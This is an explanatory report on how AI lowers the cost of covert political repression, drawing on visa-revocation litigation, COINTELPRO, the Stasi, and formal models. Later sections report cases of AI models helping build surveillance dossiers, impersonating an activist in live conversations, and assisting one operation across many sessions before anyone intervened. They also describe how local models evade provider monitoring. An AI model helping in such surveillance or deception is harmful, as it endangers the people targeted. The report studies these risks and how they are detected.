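The government also argued that noncitizens have weaker speech rights than citizens in deportation cases. Congress and the president have very broad power over immigration. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Supreme Court allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members, and it has never expressly overruled that decision. The government therefore wanted judges to ask only whether officials had given, in good faith, a reason that was legitimate on its face.

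In interviews, Rubio argued that nobody has a right to a visa and that consular officers refuse them every day for all sorts of reasons. If officers would have refused an applicant who admitted supporting Hamas, he said, they should be able to cancel the visa when they learn of that support later. He said the cancellations were about how students' actions affected the country and had nothing to do with their opinions.

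The government's lawyers made several narrower arguments as well:

- Immigration law sends disputes about deportation through each person's own case, so associations of professors couldn't challenge the whole programme.
- Anyone who alleges retaliation should have to prove that officials had no other valid ground for acting.
- The professors who stopped speaking had frightened themselves. One lawyer quoted the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's line that "anxiety is the dizziness of freedom".
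- HSI had acted against only a few of the people it investigated.

They argued that visa decisions can prevent attacks. Armstrong cited a recent firebombing in Colorado and the Boston Marathon bombing, and said, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." In his January 2025 order on antisemitism, President Trump said that Jewish students had faced threats, assault and exclusion from parts of their campuses. Rubio said that protesters had occupied buildings and kept students from going to class. In memos to Rubio, Armstrong wrote that some of the protests could strengthen antisemitism in the Middle East and endanger efforts to end the war in Gaza.

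Some of the files contained more than opinions. Police had charged Yunseo Chung, a Columbia student, with trespass and obstruction after a protest. Armstrong's memo on Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia student, repeated an accusation that he had told protesters to push pro-Israel students. Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, was married to the daughter of a senior Hamas figure. Öztürk's file contained nothing comparable, but the government could have had a reasonable case for investigating the other three. Still, it had no evidence that any of the three had given material support to terrorism, and Armstrong warned Rubio that courts would examine the decisions closely.

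### How the judge answered

Young acknowledged that noncitizens' speech rights are a complex question. He distinguished the 1952 case because Congress had specifically found that the Communist Party sought the violent overthrow of the government. He also noted that the lenient test comes from cases about people who want to enter the country, not people who already live there. He held that even under that test, political speech alone is not a legitimate reason to expel someone.

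Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects speech, and had broken administrative law by reversing an earlier policy without explaining why. But Young rejected the professors' claim that the officials' public threats were a separate violation, because the threats were aimed at noncitizens in general and not at the associations' members.

The government was also making new use of one of the legal powers, which lets the secretary of state declare a person deportable when their presence would have serious foreign-policy consequences. The government could identify only four uses before 2025, all in the 1990s, and none concerned speech inside the United States. Rubio used the power against Chung, Mahdawi, Khan Suri and Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the Columbia protests.

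The trial also showed that officials worked without definitions of key terms, a problem that would matter more if AI did the screening. Hatch's team had no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". Armstrong had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism and relied on what he called a common understanding. He testified that antisemites sometimes try to hide their views by saying they are only against Israel, not Jews. The State Department's website has a definition, under which criticism of Israel is not antisemitic if it resembles criticism of other countries.

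Analysts who disagree about which posts look "pro-Hamas" will at least make different mistakes. A language model has to apply whatever instructions it is given, so if it were told to find such posts, it would apply one vague standard to tens of thousands of accounts. If it treated every call for a ceasefire as support for Hamas, it could flag thousands of people before anyone noticed.

### Appeals and new lawsuits

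On 22 January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The order also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status. In such a challenge, the government is presumed to have retaliated unless it can show an appropriate reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot*. Young did not want to police the government indefinitely, and Supreme Court limits on nationwide orders confined the protection to those members.

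An appeals court soon suspended that protection. Both sides have appealed, as the title of AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) indicates. By late November 2026 they had filed all their arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page kept by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Knight Institute.

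The student newspaper at Stanford University won a broader ruling in August 2026. The newspaper and a former student using the name Jane Doe had challenged the laws themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the powers to revoke visas and deport people on foreign-policy grounds are unconstitutional when officials use them to punish protected speech. But Xu and Upadhyay report in *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration* that the judge declined to order the government to stop, because she considered such an order "not appropriate at this stage". The government can still appeal, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026).

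Labour unions have sued over an alleged government programme to surveil noncitizens, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists the case as still in litigation. In *CITR v. Rubio* (2026), a coalition of technology researchers is challenging a visa policy aimed at foreigners whom the government accuses of helping to censor Americans. The coalition says the policy now covers people who work on misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. Officials have used it to bar or try to remove leaders of the coalition's member organisations.

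### Charlie Kirk and help from the public

Officials also penalized speech that was not about Israel. After an assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau asked people on X to send him comments by foreigners who praised or made light of the killing. In October the State Department published six examples of people whose visas it had revoked. One was a German who had written that "when fascists die, democrats don't complain". Days later the department posted that it had heard Bluesky was "a great place to research visa revocations".

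This way of finding targets needs no AI and hardly any staff, because members of the public do the searching. They will mostly report people they dislike or posts that have already attracted attention. Software could also find a student whose post had only twelve readers.

Nobody has published a count of visas lost over speech. In March 2025 Rubio said the number of revocations might be more than 300, and by November the White House adviser Stephen Miller spoke of tens of thousands. But Rubio said in April that most of the cancelled student visas involved offences such as drunk driving. Miller's figure probably includes many such cases, so it doesn't measure political screening.

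### People who stopped speaking

The effect on people who kept their visas is better documented. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government accepted that many noncitizen writers at the Stanford newspaper had declined to cover pro-Palestinian protests. It also accepted that an editor had quit, that others had asked the paper to take down their articles, and that noncitizen students had refused to speak to its reporters on the record.

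Canary Mission had published a profile of Jane Doe. As far as she knew, no official had ever taken action against her, but she had closed her main social media account, stopped going to protests and stopped wearing a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with the Palestinian cause. Her only remaining public sign of support was a pair of watermelon earrings, which have the colours of the Palestinian flag and are easy to take off.

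Professors with permanent residence described similar choices at the Massachusetts trial. Megan Hyska of Northwestern University held back an opinion piece she had already written. Bernhard Nickel, a German philosopher at Harvard, stopped signing public letters and cancelled a visit to his terminally ill brother, who has no other family. Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University dropped an article about Hamas and Israel.

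The plaintiffs chose these witnesses, so their accounts can't show how common such decisions were. The accounts also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the witnesses mainly mentioned arrests and officials' statements. But student visa holders were starting to avoid protests two days before the first of these arrests, according to Axios, which attributed this to Trump's orders. An announcement that software is reading everyone's posts could add to the fear even if the software works badly or is never used.

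### One score used by many employers

If one company scored job applicants for many employers, its software could exclude people for their politics without a public announcement that would reveal the blacklist. This is an argument about what the technology makes possible, not evidence that any employer has used it this way.

Suppose 20 employers each interview the best fifth of their applicants. If they judge applicants independently, an average applicant has about a 1 percent chance of being rejected by all of them (0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times). If all 20 use the same score and cut-off, every employer rejects the 80 percent of applicants below the cut-off, even though each interviews as many people as before.

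Real employers would fall somewhere in between. They want different skills and set different cut-offs, and some would overrule the software. Their own judgements aren't fully independent either, because they all read the same CV. Still, the more they rely on one score, the more hiring decisions a single mistake affects. The British card index had a similar effect, but it covered only workers someone had written a card about, while software can score everyone who applies.

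Someone could deliberately make such a score reflect people's politics, for example by giving the software a list like Canary Mission's. The software could also penalize political activity without anyone intending it, by marking people down for something that often follows from that activity, such as a job with a trade union or a sudden gap in employment.

The second way might be enough to affect the teacher in the invented example. Her contract lapsed after she wrote about the mayor's family, and the gap now appears on every application she sends. If schools across the region use software that penalises gaps, they could all turn her down without knowing about the blog and without the mayor's office acting again.

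Researchers could test for political exclusion by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in a political detail, such as volunteer work for a party. If one version scored lower, they would know that the detail mattered, but not whether anyone had intended it to.

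## What AI makes cheaper and what it does not

The cases so far suggest that AI saves the most labour in building a file on someone. Nobody has shown that AI makes it much easier to get that person fired or to turn their friends against them. The table compares the cases across the five tasks that quiet repression involves.

| Task | Who did the work before | What does it now | Evidence of a saving |
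|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Stasi informers, British site managers, the operators of Canary Mission | Language models that sort posts in bulk and match anonymous accounts to names | Good in experiments, weaker in practice, where officials often start from an existing list |
| Profiling | Officers, analysts, translators and programmers | Language models that read, translate, fill in templates and write code | The strongest, though nobody has published staffing figures from before and after |
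| Acting | Informers, police, employers and visa officers | Mostly the same people, with software that files complaints and drafts messages | Some for online harassment, almost none for jobs, homes and friendships |
| Concealing | Officers who wrote cover stories, a blacklist office that destroyed each day's list of names | Mostly similar methods, plus fake accounts and models on local machines | None that anyone has measured |
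| Coordinating | Officers who planned campaigns and met informers | The same kinds of officer, with models that edit reports and write manuals | Some for paperwork, none for supervising people |

### Reading, translating and writing

An account that Anthropic connects with the surveillance company S2T sent Claude social media posts in batches of about 25, with requests for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, and a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic also banned users whom it links with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. These users compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan.

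Work like this used to require someone who knew the language and the subject. Pundyk and colleagues count linguists, trained analysts and software engineers among the people AI can partly replace, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of their article. AI therefore saves hours of work and also supplies skills that a provincial police office may be unable to hire at any price, such as Arabic.

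Models can also do the work of much rarer specialists. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of tasks such as using fragments of information to locate people. On some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts could do before.

The evidence that AI makes finding targets cheaper is less clear. Experiments show that a model can sometimes identify an anonymous writer for a few dollars, but officials often have a list of names already. The US government got most of its leads on student protesters from the website Canary Mission. An Iranian user whom Anthropic banned had built a tool to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora by adding details to an existing list.

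### Acting on a job and acting on a friendship

How hard it is to act against someone depends on who controls what that person could lose. Kerr's office charged British builders about £2 to check a name, and a single Turkish decree dismissed 50,875 people. The State Department approved the cancellation of Rümeysa Öztürk's visa on the day it received her case. AI could hardly make these steps easier. Most of the work went into choosing whose name to put on the card, the decree or the visa file, and AI does reduce that work.

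Breaking up a friendship takes more work, because somebody has to win the target's trust or know whom the target trusts. The best evidence that software could do part of this comes from fraud. OpenAI describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that used a chatbot to pose as a flirtatious receptionist for a fake dating agency. Human operators using ChatGPT then took over and pressed the victims for money. The network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

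So AI can help strangers win the trust of many people. But these victims had answered an advertisement because they wanted to meet someone, whereas a dissident has reason to be wary of a new contact. A chatbot also can't attend a peace group's meetings in a church hall.

Officials can use some kinds of leverage only with help from other officials. Anthropic points out that the Claude user looking for Uyghurs in Syria would have had to work with China's domestic security services to exploit those Uyghurs' family ties in Xinjiang.

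If this is right, AI should expand repression through jobs, visas and online accounts more than it expands campaigns like the Stasi's. A government that already controls licences or payrolls mainly needs information about whom to exclude, but to wreck a marriage it also needs people who can get close to the couple.

### Illustration: staff time for one dossier

In an example with invented figures, an officer has to turn 300 posts and articles about a critic, many in a foreign language, into a dossier. Without AI, the officer spends 10 hours reading and translating, 4 hours writing, and 2 hours checking the result against the originals. With a language model, the officer spends half an hour supplying the material and instructions, and still spends 2 hours checking.

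| Hours of staff time | Without AI | With AI, checked | With AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dossier | 16 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Dossier plus 1 hour to block a job or permit | 17 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Dossier plus a 200-hour campaign against friendships and reputation | 216 | 202.5 | 200.5 |

For the dossier alone, the labor AI saves depends mainly on checking. If each person works 160 hours a month, an office that produces 2,000 dossiers a month needs 200 people without AI, 31 with AI and checking, and about 6 with AI and no checking. An officer who hasn't read the originals might need longer to check a dossier. If checking took 4 hours per dossier, AI would make the work less than four times as fast, compared with more than six times in the table.

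The share of time AI saves across the whole operation depends on how much work remains after the dossier is finished. Including time for checking, AI saves 79 percent when a single decision is enough to harm the target, but only 6 percent when the harm takes 200 hours of work. Even a model that produced perfect dossiers instantly could save no more than about 7 percent of the time in the longer operation. A Stasi operation that occupied several officers for months would have taken far more than 200 hours, so AI would have saved an even smaller share.

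The example leaves out the cost of computers and software and the cost of obtaining the posts. It also assumes that the office would have written the same number of dossiers without AI. If cheaper dossiers lead the office to write more of them, its staff may not shrink.

### Illustration: screening 20 million adults

Suppose a government uses software to look for 10,000 activists among 20 million adults. The software flags 95 percent of the activists (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

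- Activists flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Other people flagged: 19,990,000 × 0.01 = 199,900
- Share of flags that are right: 9,500 ÷ 209,400 = 4.5 percent

Activists are so rare that if the software wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, more than 95 percent of the people it flags are not activists. For half of the flags to be right, that error rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent.

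The list is still useful to the government. Someone on it is about 90 times as likely to be an activist as a randomly chosen adult, so officials could check everyone on it a second time. If the second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 9,025 activists and 1,999 other people, so 82 percent of those left would be activists. But two programs that read the same posts will probably make some of the same mistakes, such as misreading the same jokes.

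If officers spent 2.5 hours checking each dossier, the 209,400 people on the first list would keep about 270 officers busy for a year. An office with fewer staff would have to accept more errors or set the software to flag fewer people and so miss more activists.

### What errors do to fear and obedience

A government may tolerate errors like these because the harm falls on someone else, as British employers tolerated false rumours on the blacklist. Mistakes can also spread fear. If people hear that a neighbour lost a job over a post that seemed harmless, they can't tell which posts are safe, and some will stop writing about politics.

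Errors could also defeat the purpose of punishment if they made it random, because people would then gain nothing by obeying. Obedience depends on how much it lowers a person's risk of punishment, and the share of flags that are correct is a poor measure of that. In the illustration, if the government punishes everyone the software flags, an activist has a 95 percent chance of punishment and anyone else has a 1 percent chance. Giving up activism therefore lowers the risk by 94 percentage points, even though most of the people punished did nothing.

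The gap could be much smaller for activists' friends. Suppose the software relies heavily on people's contacts and flags 60 percent of those who know an activist, whatever they have done themselves. Staying out of politics then lowers a friend's risk of being flagged by only 35 percentage points, from 95 to 60 percent. Punishing people for their associations therefore weakens the incentive to obey among those most likely to join a movement, though fear may still make them cut ties with the activist.

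The gap shrinks for everyone when the government can act against only some people. If it can pursue only 5,000 of the 209,400 people and picks them at random, about 227 will be activists. An activist's risk of being pursued then falls from 95 percent to a little over 2 percent, which many committed people would accept.

All of this assumes people can connect the punishment with politics. If a government hides its role so well that the teacher in the invented example blames falling enrolment for the loss of her contract, the loss gives her and her colleagues no reason to keep quiet. It may still stop her blogging if she has to move away or work two jobs.

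Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better engineering can't free rulers from a trade-off between two kinds of error. Officials have to choose how high a person's risk score must be before they act. A low threshold catches more innocent people and can provoke a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. The trade-off persists, they argue, because serious threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

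Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the policy on 7 December. But lockdowns affected whole cities at once, so people knew that millions of others shared their grievance. Job applicants who are rejected one at a time don't know how many others have the same grievance, so quiet repression is less likely to cause a backlash.

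### A model of prevention

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to study what happens when technology helps both a government and its opponents. It focuses on preventive repression, which is anything a government does to stop opponents before they can organise. This includes surveillance, censorship, quiet repression and arresting an activist before a protest.

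In their model, the government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, r, and the opposition chooses how much effort to put into organising, p. S(r) is the chance that prevention works. If it fails, G(p) is the chance that the opposition brings the government down. Each side wants to win but pays for its effort:

government's payoff = 1 − G(p) × [1 − S(r)] − cost of r

opposition's payoff = G(p) × [1 − S(r)] − cost of p

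Better technology, t, makes additional effort cheaper for both sides. Phones and social media help protesters coordinate, for example, and help police track them.

The government puts more into prevention when it expects more organising, but the opposition organises less when it expects more prevention, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression in the model, while the opposition's effort can rise or fall.

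Dragu and Lupu also work through a simple version in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The government does best by setting r = t × p, and the opposition by setting p = t × (1 − r). Solving the two equations together gives:

r = t² ÷ (1 + t²)

p = t ÷ (1 + t²)

chance that the government falls = t ÷ (1 + t²)²

When the level of technology, t, is 0.5, prevention works 20 percent of the time and the government has a 32 percent chance of falling. At t = 2, prevention works 80 percent of the time and the chance of falling is 8 percent, even though the opposition makes the same effort (p = 0.4) in both cases. At very low levels of technology, improvements help the opposition more than the government, so the government's chance of falling rises until t is about 0.58 and then declines.

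The numbers have no real units, so we can't use them to tell whether any actual country has passed the peak. More generally, preventive repression in the model increases even if a technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. This fits with Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, which disputes the assumption that AI one-sidedly benefits autocracies.

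The model's assumptions favor the government, though. In the model, more preventive effort always makes success more likely, so the government never provokes people by punishing the wrong ones. Dragu and Lupu mention that rulers depend on agents who may disobey, but they treat this as part of the cost and don't model the agents' choices. The model also doesn't separate the cost of reading about people from the cost of acting against them. If AI mainly lowers the cost of reading, the total cost of prevention may fall much less than enthusiasts expect.

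### Social scores and targeted arrests

In *Digital Dystopia* (2021), the economist Jean Tirole models how a government could damage friendships without informers. He assumes that people care what others think of them. The government could publish a score that combines ordinary good conduct, such as paying bills, with political loyalty. Other people can't separate the two, so someone whose score is low because of a political opinion also looks unreliable.

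If associating with low-scoring people also lowers a person's own score, the friends of someone with a low score have a reason to end the friendship. Each friend decides alone, so the government does not have to spread a rumour. Tirole finds that these methods work best where social ties are weak and people are politically docile.

This could make it much easier to isolate someone, but friends would leave only if they could see the score, so the target would know about it too. Employers could still use a secret score, as in the hiring example, where the applicant never sees the number.

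In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied how surveillance changes the way dictators deal with opponents. Xu assumes that a dictator doesn't know who secretly opposes the regime and therefore has to keep the whole population content with public services. Surveillance identifies the committed opponents, so the dictator can repress them and spend less on everyone else.

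Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. If that pattern holds for AI, cheaper profiling could also hurt people who never criticise the government.

### Whether surveillance replaces violence

Dragu and Lupu suggest that better prevention could partly explain why violent abuses have declined. The worst violence often comes after people have organised, when soldiers fire on a crowd or police round up its leaders. Surveillance that stops the crowd from forming also prevents this violence, so governments might look more humane even though they haven't become more tolerant.

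They offer this as a possible explanation and do not test it. The evidence from other researchers is mixed:

- The decline in political killing and imprisonment that Guriev and Treisman found fits the explanation, but rulers' fear of sanctions or a change in propaganda could also have caused it. Language models came too late to play a part.
- Frantz and colleagues' finding that digital repression goes with more torture and imprisonment points the other way, although governments facing stronger opposition may simply use more of everything.
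- Xu's county comparison is better evidence of cause, and it shows arrests going up. The surveillance systems were older than language models, and all the counties were in one country.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Arresting an activist before a protest is a form of preventive repression, so arrests could increase while massacres decline. The evidence is compatible with surveillance replacing some violence against crowds, but it does not show that surveillance replaces prison. East Germany, Turkey and China all kept imprisoning people.

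A better test would compare similar regions before and after police adopted AI. It would count job losses and visa refusals as well as arrests, and would count violence against crowds separately. Without figures for covert pressure, a fall in arrests could mean either that repression had declined or that officials had switched to less visible methods.

### Why cheap information may not be enough

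Repression can spoil the data that AI learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper about a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment hide their views, which leaves less useful information for training AI. The paper finds that this makes AI less accurate at censorship, and that the loss is greatest in a crisis, when a government most needs the software.

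Self-censorship should hinder a government less when it compiles a file on one known critic, whose public posts a model can summarise, than when it looks for quiet opponents among millions of people who have learned to sound loyal. The government could train its software on what exiles write in freer countries, but people at home may express themselves differently.

Producing more material also doesn't give people more time to read it, as a speaker points out in Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*. This applies as much to officials reading dossiers as to the public. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it unresolved whether these campaigns change public opinion.

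OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the account probably mattered more than the text. An operator who wants to spread a rumour therefore still needs an account with followers, which takes time to build or money to buy. A large following matters much less when the target is one person, as with the false obituary.

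The strongest reason to doubt that AI could scale this kind of repression is that repression depends on people who can refuse to take part. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. However good the dossier is, the teacher's contract lapses only if the head teacher goes along with the mayor's office.

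However, quiet repression requires less of the people who carry it out than violence does. A personnel clerk may reject a name without knowing why, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd knows what the order means. Even officials who see that the evidence is weak may cooperate, as one did in Öztürk's case.

Institutions can also make refusal irrelevant by sharing their data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used in countries from the United States to China. Among the features that enabled authoritarian practices, it lists central collections of administrative data that officials repurpose for law enforcement or political punishment, and human oversight that fails because the system's users don't follow the rules. A school that sends its staff records to a central database for payroll can't refuse if the police later search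 that database for critics.

AI might weaken resistance inside the government too. Nagawa warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats will use it to root out officials who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate. Gunitsky (2026) summarises a similar argument, made with the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen*. Dictators have often chosen loyal subordinates over capable ones, because a capable general is also best placed to stage a coup. AI could let rulers replace some subordinates or watch them more closely, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending or meetings.

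AI can already replace an analyst who summarises posts. Replacing the head teacher who decides whom to hire would require the government to take that decision away from the school, which the staff would notice. Monitoring officials also has the same problem as screening the public. If few officials are disloyal, most of those the software flags will be loyal, and a ruler who dismisses everyone it flags will have fewer people left to carry out orders.

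## How quiet repression is discovered and why AI could hide it

The known cases suggest that detecting quiet repression has mostly depended on outsiders obtaining the organisers' own records. Nobody has measured whether AI makes such repression harder to detect.

| Case | What exposed it | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Zersetzung in East Germany | Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices, and a law opened the files | Nearly 16 years from the 1976 directive |
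| FBI's COINTELPRO | A burglary, a reporter's lawsuit and a Senate inquiry | 15 years |
| British building blacklist | A newspaper article, then a regulator's raid | About 16 years |
| Turkey's ByLock list | Dismissals were public, but prosecutors admitted false matches only later | More than a year for the errors |
| Chinese police harassment | A user pasted status reports into ChatGPT | About two and a half years for the earliest campaigns |
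| Surveillance files built with Claude | The developer's own investigation | Unknown |
| US visa cancellations | Evidence and testimony at a trial | About six months |

The real delays are probably longer on average, because the table can't include undiscovered programmes. Complaints by targets rarely led outsiders to the organiser, though Wolfgang Templin's complaint to a West German magazine did.

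### The FBI's letters and the burglary that exposed them

The Church Committee, a Senate committee, later studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents on COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programmes against American political groups. According to its report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), FBI headquarters approved 2,370 of the 3,247 actions its staff proposed. FBI witnesses said the first programme began because Supreme Court rulings had made it almost impossible to prosecute Communist Party members. Mielke gave his officers a similar reason for using Zersetzung.

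The witnesses also said they had wanted to prevent violence, and they considered the programme against the Ku Klux Klan a success. The committee accepted that preventing violence is a proper aim, but found that the FBI had also targeted peaceful groups, including Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference.

Some of the letters went to husbands and wives. One woman was active in a women's peace group and a civil-rights group with Black and white members. Two informants reported that her husband had been asking suspicious questions about her and the Black men in the civil-rights group. The informants didn't know whether his suspicions were true, but the FBI sent him an anonymous letter to confirm them. Four months later, the local FBI office reported that the couple had separated and that the letter had "certainly contributed very strongly".

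That claim should be treated with caution. Headquarters told its offices to claim credit for a result whenever they were in doubt, and it often rewarded agents who reported results. Even so, the offices reported results for only 22 percent of the approved actions.

The FBI also approached employers. After a priest let the Black Panther Party use his church for a breakfast programme, the FBI sent his bishop an anonymous letter and made three anonymous phone calls to him, and the priest was soon transferred. An employee of the Urban League, a civil-rights organisation, lost their job after the FBI spoke to a contact at a foundation that funded the League.

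On 8 March 1971, antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole more than 1,000 documents. They sent copies to a senator, a congressman and three newspapers. According to MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO* (2019), the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* alerted the FBI, and only the *Washington Post* decided to publish. The FBI formally ended its COINTELPRO programmes seven weeks after the break-in, citing security.

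One stolen page carried the heading "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the FBI. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked for the documents that explained it. The government refused several times, so he sued, and the Justice Department released some of them in late 1973. Congress had declined to investigate in April 1971. It agreed to a full inquiry in January 1975, nearly four years after the papers were stolen, and only after the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home.

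Even the Senate committee couldn't establish whether the FBI had stopped. The FBI first said it had found no similar actions after April 1971, then located two, and the committee discovered a third. Any others would be recorded in the FBI's more than 500,000 case files, which nobody had searched.

### How AI could make campaigns harder to detect

AI could reduce the number of people who know about a campaign of repression. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If five know, it is about 5 percent. Over ten years, a campaign known to 50 people would almost certainly be revealed, while one known to five would have about a 60 percent chance of staying secret.

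COINTELPRO suggests that insiders talk less than they do in the illustration. In 1968 the FBI extended a single COINTELPRO programme to 41 field offices, yet the COINTELPRO name stayed secret until the burglary. If insiders rarely talk, removing them does less to hide a campaign than it does in the illustration.

Insiders also help once an investigation begins. When British MPs questioned Ian Kerr, they learned how a name check worked, and Peter Hatch's testimony revealed how much the US government had relied on Canary Mission. If software picks the names, a court can question the official who set it up, but that official may not know why it picked a particular name.

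AI could also remove the repetition that exposes a campaign. Templin's visitors all had similar cards, and an awkward Japanese hashtag helped OpenAI connect accounts that had attacked Sanae Takaichi. A language model can word every message differently and write natural Japanese.

AI can also imitate a particular person. The FBI had to copy the handwriting and spelling of a typical member of one Black organisation for a letter to a leader's wife. Anthropic describes a more ambitious impersonation by people it links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators oppose the Iranian government, but a security service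 could use the same method to turn friends against a dissident without first recruiting one of them.

Software could also spread the harm across many small events, such as a delayed permit, a few complaints to a platform and a lukewarm reference from a former employer. Each event has an ordinary explanation, and different organisations hold the records. The teacher in the invented example would need evidence from her school, her friends and the company hosting her blog just to show that her three losses were connected.

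The skill shown in a covert act used to give investigators a clue to who was behind it. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue in hacking, because AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a well-funded team. The same reasoning should apply to harassment, where a well-written forgery in a foreign language may now come from a security service, a contractor or one angry person.

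No documented case shows that AI made a campaign of quiet repression impossible to detect. That is weak reassurance, because outsiders wouldn't know about such a case.

### The records that AI leaves behind

Stasi officers kept their written plans in their own building, but a user who plans a covert campaign with AI can leave those plans in the developer's logs. For example, the user whom Anthropic connects with United Arab Emirates officials tried to make an influence operation untraceable, but the file of standing instructions for Claude named the senior officials who were supposed to receive the work.

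A developer can also recognise text that its model produced. OpenAI investigated a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, who generated seven posts with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which had declared a connection to Rybar, so readers would have had little reason to link the accounts. In the Chinese police case, the posts that OpenAI found had apparently not come from ChatGPT, so its investigators had to search for rare phrases and suspicious dates.

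Shared infrastructure, such as servers or network connections, can also link accounts. Anthropic used it to find a second group of accounts in a Chinese operation that wrote news briefings for officials. Anthropic has high confidence that both groups belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients. Linking accounts is generally easier than finding out who is paying for the work.

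Developers can also help one another detect misuse. Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about activity on its own platform. A user who switches to another company's AI after a ban may therefore still get caught.

AI may also help investigators read what they obtain. No committee in 1976 could have read 500,000 FBI case files, but a language model could pick out the ones investigators should read. It would miss some and misread others, and the investigators would still need access to the files.

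Monitoring by developers has gaps. In one of the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, Claude helped across many sessions before anyone intervened. Even when a company bans the user, it may not warn the people named in a dossier, so they may never learn that it exists.

### Models that run on a government's own computers

All of this depends on the developer seeing the requests. Mali's surveillance platform uses a local model, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant who built it had no effect on the finished product. Anthropic's investigators can't see whose phone number an officer enters or what the dossier contains.

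The Chinese police apparently also ran most of their AI locally. If the ChatGPT user had used a local model for the status reports too, the false obituary and the imitation accounts would still have been visible online, but outsiders would have had much less evidence connecting them. More careful users or better open-weight models could remove this source of evidence.

A local model can still leave logs, and so can the databases and email systems around it. But the government controls these records and can set the software to keep none. Outsiders would have to rely on leaks, raids, court orders and opened archives, which took about 15 years in the British, American and East German cases. Provider monitoring is therefore most likely to catch officials who are careless, lack good local models or prefer a foreign one.

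### What human-rights indices count

Researchers who compare repression across countries often use one of three datasets. The Political Terror Scale grades each country from 1 to 5 on political imprisonment, torture, killings and disappearances, based on annual reports by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. CIRIGHTS scores governments on a wide range of rights, including speech and workers' rights, but its measure of physical integrity covers the same four abuses as the Political Terror Scale.

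V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks experts on each country detailed questions. Its index of physical violence covers torture and political killings, but other questions come closer to quiet repression. Experts rate how far the government represses civil-society groups, using answer options that mention firings and the denial of social services. They also answer questions about the harassment of journalists and whether people can discuss politics freely, even in private.

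Suppose a government releases all 500 of its political prisoners and arranges for employers to turn away 5,000 critics. Its Political Terror Scale grade and its CIRIGHTS score for political imprisonment would probably improve. V-Dem's violence index might not change, because it doesn't count prisoners. The released prisoners would be better off, but ten times as many people would be under pressure.

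V-Dem's broader questions could detect the change only if its experts knew about it. They would probably hear about a wave of public dismissals like Turkey's. But if 5,000 people each believed they had simply failed to get a job, there might be nothing for anyone to report. A country's score on civil liberties could then improve along with its score on violence.

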